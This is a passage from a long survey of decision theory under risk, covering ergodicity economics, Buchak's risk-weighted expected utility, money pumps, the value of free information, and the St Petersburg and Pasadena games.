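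His solution is to find a function of wealth whose growth rate is ergodic, and to maximize that rate. The function is wealth itself when gambles add or remove fixed sums, and the logarithm of wealth when they multiply wealth, as the coin does. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) presents this as a general account of how individuals choose, called "ergodicity economics".

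According to Peters, economists began by averaging wealth over possible outcomes, noticed that people rejected the resulting advice, and blamed psychology. He argues that they then introduced utility functions to make up for their mistake, which was to average over outcomes instead of over time. In his account, a person with no special dislike of risk will look bold when she bets fixed sums and cautious when she bets shares of her wealth. He suggests that differences in how people treat risk may therefore come more from their circumstances than from their characters.

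Refusing the coin gamble is consistent with expected utility theory, because someone with logarithmic utility would refuse it. Peters accepts that his equations match the theory's when the utility function is chosen to fit, but he objects to the interpretation. In his view, an average over possible outcomes makes sense for an individual only if she can share resources with copies of herself in parallel universes.

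The size of the stake is also part of the problem with the coin. If a player bets only a quarter of her wealth on each toss, her wealth rises by 12.5% or falls by 10%, and her typical wealth grows by about 0.6% a toss.

### Objections from economists

Economists reply that expected utility theory never assumed what Peters says it did. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) explain in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that an agent can use the theory for a choice she makes only once. She does not expect to receive the average utility, and none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is about repetition. Every decision under uncertainty involves imagining outcomes that may never happen, and this doesn't require parallel universes.

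Doctor and colleagues also construct a case in which maximizing the growth rate leads to a terrible choice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. The first divides her wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving her with a tiny fraction of a cent. The second multiplies her wealth by 10 each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by 10^(−200,000), so she has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. But the average change in the base-10 logarithm of her wealth is −3 a round for the first process and about −19 for the second, so a growth maximizer would choose the first.

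The example relies on an absurdly small number, and the disaster would eventually happen in an endless game, but this game lasts only three rounds. Someone with logarithmic utility at every level of wealth would make the same terrible choice, so the example is also an objection to using that function without limits. An expected utility maximizer is free to avoid that choice by using a different function, for instance one on which having a trillionth of a cent is no worse than having a billionth, but Peters wanted to remove this freedom.

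A more ordinary difficulty is that people face some choices only once. Rao (2021), in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, asks why anyone should judge a single gamble as if she would repeat it forever. A defender of Peters can answer that few financial decisions stand alone, because people can't invest tomorrow what they lose today. This answer is fair for investments, but much less so for surgery, where nothing compounds and there may be no quantity whose growth we could measure.

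It is also unclear how a growth maximizer should separate single choices from repeated ones. In an online comment, Matthew Ford observes that any finite series of multiplying bets can be restated as one gamble. Two tosses of Peters's coin give her the same chances of the same amounts of money as a single draw for $225, $90 or $36 with the probabilities above. But if we judge one-off gambles by their average and repeated ones by their growth rate, she should accept the draw and refuse the tosses.

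Doctor and colleagues add that economists already study processes in which wealth grows multiplicatively, especially in finance and the theory of lifetime saving. These economists usually don't assume ergodicity, and they account for people wanting to spend money along the way. A family with young children may reasonably choose slower growth in exchange for a steadier income.

### Do people maximize growth?

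Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey tested Kelly's problem almost directly in 2016. They gave 61 finance students and young finance professionals $25 each and let them bet for half an hour, at even odds, on a coin they knew had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could keep their final balance, up to $250. A Kelly bettor would typically need about 114 tosses to turn $25 into $250, and there was time for about 300. Only 21% of the players reached the maximum, and 28% went broke. The average payout was $91. About two thirds of the players bet on tails at some point, which no theory in this debate recommends, so many of the failures were probably plain mistakes.

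In 2021, David Meder, Oliver Hulme and their colleagues, neuroscientists in Copenhagen, published an experiment designed to compare Peters's theory with expected utility. As Peters describes it, 18 people each started with about $150 and made 312 choices between gambles with fixed sums at stake. With a similar starting sum, they also made 312 choices between gambles with fixed shares of their wealth at stake.

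In the fixed-sum condition, for example, a player might choose between a coin toss to win $40 or lose $30 and one to win $30 or lose $20. In the other condition, she might choose between a toss that doubles her wealth or removes 70% of it and one that adds 30% or removes 20%. The doubling toss has the higher average return, 15% against 5%. But repeating it would shrink her typical wealth by about 23% a round, while repeating the other would increase it by about 2%.

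The experimenters estimated each person's relative risk aversion in each of the two conditions. Peters predicts a value of 0 when fixed sums are at stake and 1 when shares of wealth are. If a person has one stable utility function and treats each choice as final, the two estimates should be the same. All 18 people were more cautious when shares of their wealth were at stake. Peters considers the estimates reasonably close to his predictions, given that the participants had only an hour to get used to each condition.

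Doctor and colleagues, who discuss a preliminary version of the study, object that the choices weren't final. At the end of each condition, the experimenters picked ten of the 312 rounds at random, applied them in sequence, and limited the result to between nothing and about $560. Expected utility theory should therefore apply to the final payment. Participants could hardly work out how a single choice would affect that payment, especially when the amounts multiplied. People tend to dislike gambles whose odds they can't assess, which could explain why participants were more cautious when the amounts multiplied, even if they weren't concerned with growth.

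This is a plausible alternative, but it predicts only that people will be more cautious in the multiplying condition, whereas Peters also predicted by how much. The study does show that we can't infer a fixed utility function by treating each choice as final. With 18 participants, it is much weaker evidence that they were maximizing growth. Haghani and Dewey's players, who had a simpler problem and knew the coin's bias, often didn't come close to doing so.

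Opinions about the theory remain sharply divided. Toda (2023) calls it pseudoscience. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), Matthew Ford and John Kay describe it as traditional growth maximization with a new metaphysical justification. In a 2023 reply, Hulme, Peters and others argue that Ford and Kay are wrong to think the theory applies only where no uncertainty is left. They also cite the laboratory results as evidence that its predictions differ from those of expected utility. Ford and Kay (2024) answer that the reply misreads their paper and does not refute their criticism.

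## Whether it is irrational to depart from expected utility

A growth maximizer judges a series of bets differently from a single bet. Timing also matters to anyone who rejects the independence axiom, because her preference between two options can change once she learns how part of a gamble has turned out. Opponents of theories like Buchak's argue that such preferences are irrational because she will lose money she could easily have kept.

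### The Allais choice in two stages

Allais's gamble A pays $1 million for certain, while B pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 89, $5 million on tickets 90 to 99, and nothing on ticket 100. Someone who values every dollar equally and has the risk function r(p) = p³ prefers A, because B is worth only about $974,300 to her.

Now suppose the draw has two stages. First the organizers announce whether the ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, she gets $1 million and the game ends. If it isn't, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million.

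Before the announcement, planning to take the certain million at the second stage gives her the same chances as A, and planning to gamble gives her the same chances as B. She prefers A, so she plans to take the million. But if she reaches the second stage, the gamble is worth about $3.76 million to her, so she would rather gamble.

This can't happen to an expected utility maximizer. The first 89 tickets add 0.89u(1) to the value of both plans, so the plan that is better before the announcement is still better after it.

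### Three ways of choosing over time

A naive chooser follows whichever plan looks best at each moment, without asking whether she will keep to it. Suppose she owns B, and a dealer offers to swap it for A for $10,000. She accepts, because she prefers $990,000 for certain to B. If the ticket turns out to be one of the last eleven, she pays another $10,000 to swap back, and has spent $20,000 to get what she started with. If it is one of the first 89, the swap made no difference and she has lost $10,000. Either way, she would have been better off keeping B.

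A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and works backwards from them. She knows that she will gamble at the second stage, so she treats the two-stage draw as equivalent to B. If the dealer offers her A with no second choice, she will pay up to about $25,700 for it, even though she could get A for free by entering the draw and then taking the certain million.

A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out. She takes the million at the second stage, although she would gamble if she considered only the rest of the game, and she pays the dealer nothing.

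According to Briggs, Buchak replies that these two ways of taking an agent's money rest on incompatible assumptions, because the first works only if the agent doesn't look ahead and the second only if the agent does. Buchak regards naive choice as a poor model of rational choice and thinks her theory can be combined with either sophisticated or resolute choice. So the serious objection concerns the sophisticated chooser, and resolute choice is the obvious way to avoid it.

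### Should she stick to her plan?

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), partly because resolute people do better by their own standards. They get the outcome they wanted at the start, and they don't have to pay anyone to hold them to their plan.

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that the money-pump argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. It treats the second stage as a new problem, in which the risks the agent has already run no longer matter. Someone who rejects independence thinks that the parts of a gamble affect one another's value, so she has no reason to ignore the other parts once they are over. In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then asks for another toss,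 since his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, but she refuses because he has already had his chance.

The mother is clearly being reasonable, but her case differs from the lottery. The toss made it fair for Abigail to have the treat, and an expected utility maximizer can count that fairness as part of the outcome. It is harder to say why someone should turn down a gamble she considers worth $3.76 million because she once had a chance, now gone, of drawing one of the first 89 tickets.

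Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser. He denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to each action separately and not to whole plans. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, relies on the similar principle that a choice's rationality doesn't depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. If this principle is right, someone with her preferences would be wrong to choose the certain million at the second stage, whatever she planned.

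Another objection is that the sophisticated chooser trusts her later self too much. If it is irrational to refuse the dealer's offer, she can reach the second stage only by making a mistake, and someone who has just made one mistake may make another. Gustafsson avoids this problem by assuming only that she stays rational as long as she has made no mistakes. Suppose it would be rational to refuse the offer. Then she could reach the second stage without a mistake, so she would choose rationally there and gamble. But refusing would then give her B, which is worse than paying $10,000 for A, so it would not be rational to refuse. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) uses a pump of the same kind against circular preferences.

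Gustafsson thinks money pumps show that rationality requires completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

Buchak replies that the sophisticated chooser hasn't passed up anything she could have had. At the start she can decide whether to pay, but she can't decide what she will do later, so "don't pay, then take the million" was never one of her options. Ahmed answers that she won't take the million because she won't want to, not because she can't. He compares her to a man who would like one glass of wine but would rather have none than two, and who knows that after the first he will want a second. It is sensible for him to have none, but we would still blame his weakness of will for his missing out on the one glass. Ahmed thinks that Buchak's theory makes people who follow it lose out in the same way.

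Ahmed is right that the option was available. But the charge of irrationality also depends on Gustafsson's principle that only what can still happen matters, and someone who judges gambles as wholes has little reason to accept it. The money pump does force her either to carry out plans she would now rather abandon or sometimes to pay to restrict her own choices, and both policies are unattractive.

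### Paying to avoid information

Suppose she can choose between A and B now or after hearing the announcement. If she waits, her chances will be the same as under B, so she would pay not to hear the announcement.

The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that free information never makes an expected utility maximizer's decision worse on average. Suppose the information will tell her which of several events E has occurred. If she waits, she can choose the best act a for each event, and

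Σ P(E) × max EU(a given E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(a given E).

The left side is the value of choosing after she knows, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because whichever act she would choose now is still available after each possible answer. The proof assumes that a gamble's value is the average of its values given each answer, which is not true in theories that violate independence. Wakker showed in 1988 that, on the usual assumptions about looking ahead, any agent who violates independence will avoid free information in some cases.

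In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak argues that this can be reasonable because true information can mislead. If the ticket is number 100, the announcement raises her probability of a $5 million ticket from 10% to 91%. She then gambles and gets nothing, whereas without the announcement she would have had $1 million. A cautious person may decide that this danger outweighs the benefit of hearing the announcement. She isn't averse to information in general. She would pay up to $4,000 to learn the ticket's exact number before choosing, because that couldn't mislead her.

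Ahmed objects that she won't regret hearing the announcement, whatever it turns out to be. If the ticket is one of the first 89, the announcement makes no difference. If it is one of the last eleven, she will be glad she didn't commit herself to A. She knows this in advance and still pays to avoid hearing it. Buchak answers that her preferences before and after the announcement are each right for what she knows at the time, and that neither point of view is better.

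Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) go further, arguing that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs. One could treat this as a reason to reject such caution, but others doubt Good's conclusion for reasons unrelated to risk aversion. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls it clearly false. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that gathering free information is rational only when it is a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem doesn't extend to plausible rules for people with imprecise beliefs.

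So avoiding free information is not always a sign of irrationality. The lottery is a particularly bad case for Buchak, though, because the announcement is accurate, the probabilities are precise, and hearing it doesn't affect the prizes. A resolute chooser can listen to the announcement and keep to her plan, which gives a defender of Buchak another reason to prefer resolute choice.

### One bet or a hundred

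Briggs discusses a different drawback in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015). For someone who abandons the principle, the value of one part of a gamble can depend on the other parts, so she may choose differently when she considers only a small part of her situation than when she considers all of it.

For example, someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally will refuse a bet that wins $12 if a coin lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails, because the bet is worth −$4.50 to her. She will also refuse the same bet on tails, even though the two bets together pay $2 for certain. Under Buchak's theory, she should take both if she considers them together, so she makes a mistake only if she considers them separately.

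It is less clear what she should do about bets that come one after another. In 1963 Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would take a hundred such bets. The hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and have about a one-in-2,300 chance of losing money overall.

Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximizer can't consistently accept a series of 100 bets if he would refuse a single one at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. However the first 99 bets turn out, he would rather not take the last one, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The proof needs the premise about wealth, because someone who refuses the bet now but would accept it after winning a little may reasonably take the whole series. The premise always holds for a CARA agent who refuses the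 bet once, since his choices don't depend on his wealth.

The colleague's preferences make sense in Buchak's theory. The table shows what each bet in a package is worth, on average, to someone with r(p) = p² and to a CARA agent with α = 0.01.

| Bets in the package | r(p) = p² | CARA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25.00 | −$35.54 |
| 2 | −$6.25 | −$35.54 |
| 3 | $3.13 | −$35.54 |
| 10 | $23.57 | −$35.54 |
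| 100 | $41.55 | −$35.54 |
| 1,000 | $47.32 | −$35.54 |

The first person accepts any package of three or more bets and values a hundred at about $4,155. The CARA agent would pay about $3,554 to avoid the same hundred. This looks like a clear advantage for Buchak's theory, since most people would think the colleague sensible and the CARA agent absurdly timid.

### Thoma's dilemma

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, turns this apparent advantage into an objection. People rarely get the chance to accept a hundred bets at once, but they face small risks every day. Suppose the colleague has r(p) = p² and is offered Samuelson's bet once a day for a hundred days. If he is resolute, he will plan to accept every bet and carry out that plan, even though he was supposed to be an example of someone who sensibly refuses the single bet.

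If he is sophisticated and knows which day is the last, he will refuse that day's bet, then the previous day's, and so on back to the first. He loses the whole benefit of the series, and would have paid thousands of dollars to commit himself to accepting the bets. But in real life we seldom know which risk will be our last, and Thoma argues that in that case even a sophisticated chooser should accept a bet if he thinks it likely enough that many more will follow.

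The conclusion applies to other small risks too, because Buchak's risk function applies to utility from every source. As the number of independent bets grows, the average value of each one approaches its expected utility. Someone who makes a single plan for her whole life will therefore treat small risks almost exactly as an expected utility maximizer does. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) raised a similar problem about prizes that are themselves gambles, but here the extra uncertainty comes from the person's own later choices.

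A defender of Buchak could say that people may plan over whatever period they like. Thoma replies that the risk function then no longer describes a steady attitude to risk. Suppose someone can either cycle to work and arrive on time or take a train that may be early or late, with stakes like those of Samuelson's bet. With r(p) = p², she cycles if she plans two days at a time and takes the train if she plans three. Her risk function is the same in both cases, so it is of little use for predicting what she will do or for guiding her choice.

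Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, accepts that the theories often agree but thinks they differ in the cases that matter most. Some decisions, such as whether to start a war, have stakes too large for a lifetime of small risks to balance out. An even chance of winning $2 million or losing $1 million is worth about −$250,000 to someone with r(p) = p², and a hundred of Samuelson's bets in the background hardly change that value. She will also keep preferring a safe option to a risky one with the same average, however many times she faces the choice. If she is sophisticated, she may become cautious again towards the end of her life, when few other risks remain. Wilkinson compares this with the usual advice to move savings into safer investments before retirement.

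This is a good answer to the claim that Buchak's theory is no real alternative to expected utility, but it does much less to defend the everyday caution that made the theory attractive. Wilkinson suggests that people who are cautious about small bets may have more extreme risk functions than we thought. But a risk function steep enough to make someone who also faces many other risks cautious about small bets leads to absurd caution about large bets, as with the person who values a coin toss for £1 million at about £31.

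### Many agents choosing alike

A person can repeat a choice only a limited number of times in her life, but many people may face the same choice. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that this matters if evidential decision theory is correct. On that theory, an agent should judge each act by what she should expect to happen given that she does it, and her choice is also evidence about what others choose. If she takes a risk, agents who think as she does have probably taken similar risks.

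Suppose she can rescue one person for certain or spin a roulette wheel that gives her one chance in 37 of rescuing 38. With r(p) = p² and equal value for every life, the wheel is worth about 0.03 lives to her. If 1,000 agents always choose as she does and each would spin a separate wheel, she still prefers the certain rescues. With more than about 16,500 agents, she prefers the wheels. A CARA agent who prefers the single certain rescue also prefers the certain rescues for any finite number of agents.

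Wilkinson's stronger argument concerns an infinite universe, which several leading cosmological theories predict. If infinitely many agents choose as a person does, the option with the higher average is practically certain to have the better result overall, on a natural way of comparing infinite totals. Even an extremely cautious person should then choose that option. This still holds if other agents tend to do the opposite, provided there are fewer of them.

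The argument assumes that the value of an outcome is the sum of the good and bad in it, wherever they occur, so it applies more naturally to moral decisions than to selfish ones. It also needs the gambles to be largely independent. Bets on separate roulette wheels are independent, but if all the agents are betting that the same medical theory is true, they will win or lose together, and adding more agents only makes one gamble larger. Wilkinson replies that the results of different agents should be less correlated the further apart the agents are. This is plausible when the results depend on local accidents, but not when they depend on a law of nature.

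Someone who accepts causal decision theory can ignore the argument, because on that theory only the effects of her own act matter. Wilkinson also allows that people who find risk neutrality absurd may treat the argument as a reason to reject evidential decision theory.

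## The St Petersburg and Pasadena games

Every gamble so far has had a finite average payoff, even when people disagreed about how much the average should matter. Other gambles have an infinite average, or none at all, although each of their prizes is finite. Someone who wants to maximize expected utility has to decide what to do when there is no finite number to maximize.

In the St Petersburg game, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player wins $2^n if the first head comes on toss n. She has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on, so her average winnings in dollars are

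1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is greater than any finite sum. If she is risk-neutral about money, she should pay any fee to play. Yet three times out of four she will win $4 or less, and if the fee is $1 million, her chance of winning it back is about one in 524,000.

### The Bernoullis and Cramér

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game of this kind in a letter to Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713. One person rolls a die until it shows a six and pays the other 1 coin if this takes one roll, with the payment doubling for each additional roll. Montmort answered that such problems "have no difficulty", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he never did the calculation. The expected payment is a sum in which each term is 5/3 times the one before, so it grows without limit.

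In 1728 Gabriel Cramér replaced the die with a coin and suggested two solutions. His prizes were 1, 2, 4 coins and so on, half of those above. His first solution was that a sensible man gets no more pleasure from an enormous fortune than from 10 or 20 million coins. If we treat every prize over 2^24 coins, or about 17 million, as worth 2^24 coins, the game is worth 13 coins. His second solution was that the value of money might rise with its square root. The average utility is then about 1.71, which is the utility of 2.9 coins.

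Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm in 1738, in the journal of the St Petersburg academy that gave the game its name. For someone with no other wealth, the average of ln(2^n) is 2 ln 2, which equals ln 4, so the game with prizes of $2^n is worth $4. With logarithmic utility, richer people should pay more, up to about $11 for someone who owns $1,000 and about $21 for a millionaire. Ole Peters's growth maximizer would pay the same amounts, because she also maximizes the average logarithm of her wealth.

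Buchak's theory also gives the game a modest price. Someone who values every dollar equally and has the risk function r(p) = p² values the game at $3, which is the average of the lower payoff from two independent plays.

### Menger's faster-growing prizes

The mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that diminishing utility solves the problem only for these particular prizes. If a person's utility has no upper limit, for every n there is a prize with a utility of at least 2^n. Offering her that prize if the first head comes on toss n makes her average utility infinite again.

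Prizes of $4^n bring the paradox back for Cramér's square root utility. For logarithmic utility, the prizes have to be e^(2^n) dollars, which is about $3,000 on the third toss and $79 trillion on the fifth. Someone with logarithmic utility would give up everything she owned to play this game, and so would a growth maximizer. Prizes of $4^n also bring the paradox back for the risk function r(p) = p², because each step up to the next prize adds $3 to the game's value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchak accepts that her theory doesn't solve the paradox by itself.

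Modern authors therefore usually state the prizes directly as 2^n units of utility, whatever the player values. They disagree about how bad it would be for the game to have infinite value. James Joyce finds it absurd that the player must prefer the game to every possible payoff, so that however much she wins, she would give it back to play again.

Alan Hájek and Harris Nover think there is good reason to accept the infinite value. If the organizers stop the game after ten tosses and pay nothing when all ten land tails, the game is worth 10 units. If they stop after eleven, it is worth 11, and so on. The full game is better than all the shortened versions, so no finite price is too high. This argument is strong if we value the shortened games at their average payoffs, but someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable can doubt whether the version that stops after a thousand tosses is worth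 1,000 units.

### Could anyone offer the game?

Richard Jeffrey dismissed the problem, arguing that anyone who offers the game must be lying about how much they can pay. Suppose the bank has $2^40, about $1.1 trillion. Each of the first 40 tosses contributes $1 to the average payout. If all 40 land tails, which has probability 1/2^40, the player gets all the bank's money, and this adds another $1 to the average. The game is therefore worth $41, and doubling the bank's funds would add only $1.

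Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, suppose that most people would pay no more than $25 to play the St Petersburg game. That figure is an impression, not an experimental result, but it happens to equal the average payoff if the bank has $2^24 (about $17 million). People may reasonably doubt that anyone could pay the larger prizes, so their reluctance to pay much for a game played for money is no evidence that they reject expected value.

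The game is harder to dismiss when the prizes are not money. The economist Robert Aumann suggested experiences, such as climbing a mountain or entering a monastery, and others imagine days in heaven. The game also does not have to take long, because a dart thrown at a line can replace the coin. Half of the line stands for a head on the first toss, the next quarter for a head on the second, and so on.

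Hájek and Michael Smithson raise a more serious difficulty for Jeffrey. If the player thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the offer is genuine, accepting it still has infinite expected utility, because a trillionth of infinity is infinite. To avoid this result, she has to give a probability of exactly zero to the possibility that someone can pay.

### A game with no average

Nover and Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in *Vexing expectations* (2004). As in the St Petersburg game, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins $2^n/n when n is odd and loses $2^n/n when n is even. The Altadena game pays $1 more in every case.

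| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Pasadena | $2 | −$2 | $2.67 | −$4 | $6.40 | −$10.67 |
| Altadena | $3 | −$1 | $3.67 | −$3 | $7.40 | −$9.67 |

Multiplying each Pasadena payoff by its probability cancels the 2^n and leaves

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …,

which adds up to ln 2, or about 0.69. So the game seems to be worth 69 cents. But if we follow each positive term with two negative ones, we get

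(1 − 1/2) − 1/4 + (1/3 − 1/6) − 1/8 + … = 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …,

which is half the original series, and so adds up to half of ln 2. We have used exactly the same terms.

Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that the terms of a series like this can be reordered to add up to any number. To reach 2, for example, we add the positive terms 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on until the total passes 2, which happens at 1/15. We then subtract 1/2, add more positive terms until the total passes 2 again, subtract 1/4, and continue. We can always get past 2 again because the positive terms alone have an infinite sum, as do the negative ones. The total settles at 2 because the terms shrink toward zero.

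Two examples count against adding the terms in the order of the tosses. Nover and Hájek imagine that the organizers write each payoff on a card, drop the cards and pick them up in a different order. Nobody would think that the game had changed. A single throw of a dart could also produce the same payoffs with the same probabilities, and there would be no tosses to put in order.

The philosopher Alan Baker replied in *Putting Expectations in Order* that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order. He thinks the problem with the Pasadena game is that the theory gives conflicting answers, whereas Nover and Hájek think the problem is that it gives none.

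On either view, the theory fails to explain why the Altadena game is better. Terrence Fine proved that the standard axioms allow any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games, so someone could value Pasadena at $50 and Altadena at $10 without violating them. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2008) regard this as a refutation of the standard theory and call for new axioms.

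The problem also affects ordinary choices. Suppose someone is deciding between pizza and Chinese food, and thinks each has a tiny chance of leading to a Pasadena game. Neither dinner then has an expected utility, however small the chance.

### Accepting that it has no value

In *No expectations* (2006), Mark Colyvan thinks the Pasadena game reveals a limit of standard decision theory, but one we can largely overcome by adding other rules. For example, we should choose the Altadena game over the Pasadena game because it statewise dominates it, which we can see without calculating an expected value.

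Dominance doesn't settle much beyond that choice. Suppose the Altadena game paid $1 less than the Pasadena game if the first head came on toss 100, and $1 more in every other case. Neither game would then dominate the other, even though the exception has a probability of less than one in 10^30. Dominance also doesn't rank a Pasadena game against a sure $100. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) examines the view that stochastic dominance is the only rule for choosing under risk. On that view, an agent may choose either the game or the $100.

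Colyvan also argued that the question of whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed. Hájek and Nover (2006), in *Perplexing expectations*, reply that it is a proper question and that further axioms might answer it. Having no answer would be a problem mainly because it would affect other choices. As the example of the two dinners shows, anyone who gives such games some probability would also have no answer about nearly everything else, except where one option dominates.

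### Adding up the differences

In 2008 Colyvan proposed a rule that compares two options by averaging the differences between their payoffs. For each state of the world, we subtract what one option pays from what the other pays and multiply the difference by the state's probability. The sum of these results is the relative expectation. The Altadena game pays $1 more than the Pasadena game in every state, so its relative expectation is $1. If it paid $1 less on toss 100, its relative expectation would still be almost exactly $1. The rule also explains why a St Petersburg game with $1 added to every prize is better than the original, although both have infinite averages.

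Martin Peterson gave a counterexample to it. Two games pay the usual St Petersburg prizes plus a bonus, a free play of another St Petersburg game. The first game gives the bonus if the first head comes on toss 2, and the second gives it if the first head comes on toss 3. The first game is plainly better, because it gives twice the chance of the same bonus. But it is infinitely better in one state and infinitely worse in another, so the expected difference between the games is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

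Paul Bartha's more complex theory measures an option by comparing it with two others. For someone who values every dollar equally, a St Petersburg game with $1 added to every prize is as good as an even chance of playing the original game or one with $2 added, so it lies halfway between them. The theory can therefore make precise comparisons among games that all have infinite value. However, it can give two gambles the same measure even when one is strictly better, so it doesn't always tell us which to choose.

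Colyvan's rule also needs a list of states that both games share. If the games use separate coins, it matters which outcomes we pair. Wilkinson explains in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that Colyvan and Hájek, and later Christopher Meacham, solved this by pairing outcomes by rank. We compare the two medians, the two 90th percentiles, and so on. Two Pasadena games played with different coins are then equally good. A St Petersburg game with a coin that lands heads only 40% of the time is better than one with a fair coin, because the tosses tend to last longer and the prizes at every rank are at least as high.

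But this doesn't give the Pasadena game a price. If we subtract a sure $100 from each of its payoffs, the differences still alternate between huge gains and huge losses, and their probability-weighted sum still depends on the order in which we add the terms.

### Averages over many plays

In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran argues that a player should value a single play of the Pasadena game at ln 2, which the paper calls the game's weak expectation. If she decides in advance how many games to play, then the more she plays, the less likely her average winnings are to differ from ln 2 by more than a cent, or by more than any other fixed margin. The Altadena game's weak expectation is about $1.69, which is $1 higher, as it should be. When a gamble has an ordinary expectation, its weak expectation is the same.

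She has to fix the number of plays in advance because the average never settles for good. With probability 1, it will at some point rise above any level we choose and at some point fall below it. If she can stop whenever she likes, she is almost certain to make a profit eventually, even if each play costs $5, though the wait might be immensely long.

Vivian (2006), in *Considering the Pasadena "Paradox"*, denies that there is a paradox, partly on the basis of simulations. Simulations of a fixed length usually give averages near 69 cents, but they can't show that 69 cents is the right value for one play, and they will rarely reveal the extreme swings.

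Some games have no weak expectation. In Bartha's Arroyo game, the player wins $2 with probability 1/2, loses $3 with probability 1/6, wins $4 with probability 1/12, loses $5 with probability 1/20, and so on. Multiplying the payoffs by their probabilities gives the same series as before, but large payoffs are much more common than in the Pasadena game. In a million plays, the chance that at least one payoff will be over $1 million in size is about 63%, compared with 6% for the Pasadena game. One such payoff moves the average by more than $1. With a billion plays, the chance of a payoff over $1 billion in size is again about 63%, so the average doesn't settle near any number.

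Even when a game has a weak expectation, it isn't clear why the result of many plays should determine the value of one. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, describes a modified Pasadena game and argues that its weak expectation may be a very poor measure of the value of a single play. Peters's theory faced the same objection.

Sprenger and Heesen doubt that weak expectations can give the value of even a long series of plays. The argument for paying ln 2 per play ignores results very far from the average because they are so unlikely. But if we may ignore unlikely results, we could ignore only the worst ones, which leaves a game with limited losses and an infinite average gain. If we ignore only the best results, the game becomes infinitely bad. Ignoring both equally gives ln 2, but that assumes the balance between gains and losses that Easwaran's argument was supposed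 to justify.

Sprenger and Heesen think the argument does work for people whose utility for money has an upper and a lower limit. They prove a result about such a person when her utility is also continuous and always rises with money. If she is offered the average of n plays as a single payment, the amount she thinks it is worth approaches the weak expectation, ln 2, as n grows, whatever the shape of her utility function. This makes ln 2 a reasonable price per play for a long series. But two such people may still disagree about the price of a single play, so the result doesn't show that everyone should value one Pasadena game at ln 2.

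### Choosing an order for the sum

We could avoid the appeal to repeated play if we had a reason to add the terms in a particular order. One obvious option is to order them by the size of the payoffs. We first count only gains and losses of up to $10, then up to $100, and so on, and see whether the total approaches a limit. Mathematicians call this limit the principal value. It is ln 2 for the Pasadena game and also for the Arroyo game, which has no weak expectation.

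Calculating expected value by adding gains and losses in order of size doesn't always give an answer. If a game alternately pays and charges $2^n with probability 1/2^n, the terms are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, so the total switches between 1 and 0 forever. It is also not obvious why a gain of $1,000 must enter the calculation together with a loss of $1,000, except that this seems to treat gains and losses fairly.

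In *Value without Absolute Convergence*, Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011) defend a more general version of the idea. They plot each possible outcome on a graph, with its probability on one axis and its payoff on the other. They then multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results over larger and larger regions of the graph. The regions can't have holes and must expand symmetrically, which prevents anyone from counting the gains early and the losses later. If every permitted way of expanding the regions leads to the same total, that total is the gamble's value. For the Pasadena game, the value is ln 2.

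They also describe a game for which the totals differ. We can split the Pasadena game's 1/2 chance of $2 into a 1/4 chance of $1.99 and a 1/4 chance of $2.01. We then split the 1/8 chance of $2.67 into eight chances of 1/64, each paying slightly more or less than $2.67, and continue in the same way with the other gains, leaving the losses unchanged. If the regions expand only by size of payoff, the total is still ln 2. If the regions start with the most probable outcomes and gradually include less probable ones, the gains enter much later and the total is half of ln 2.

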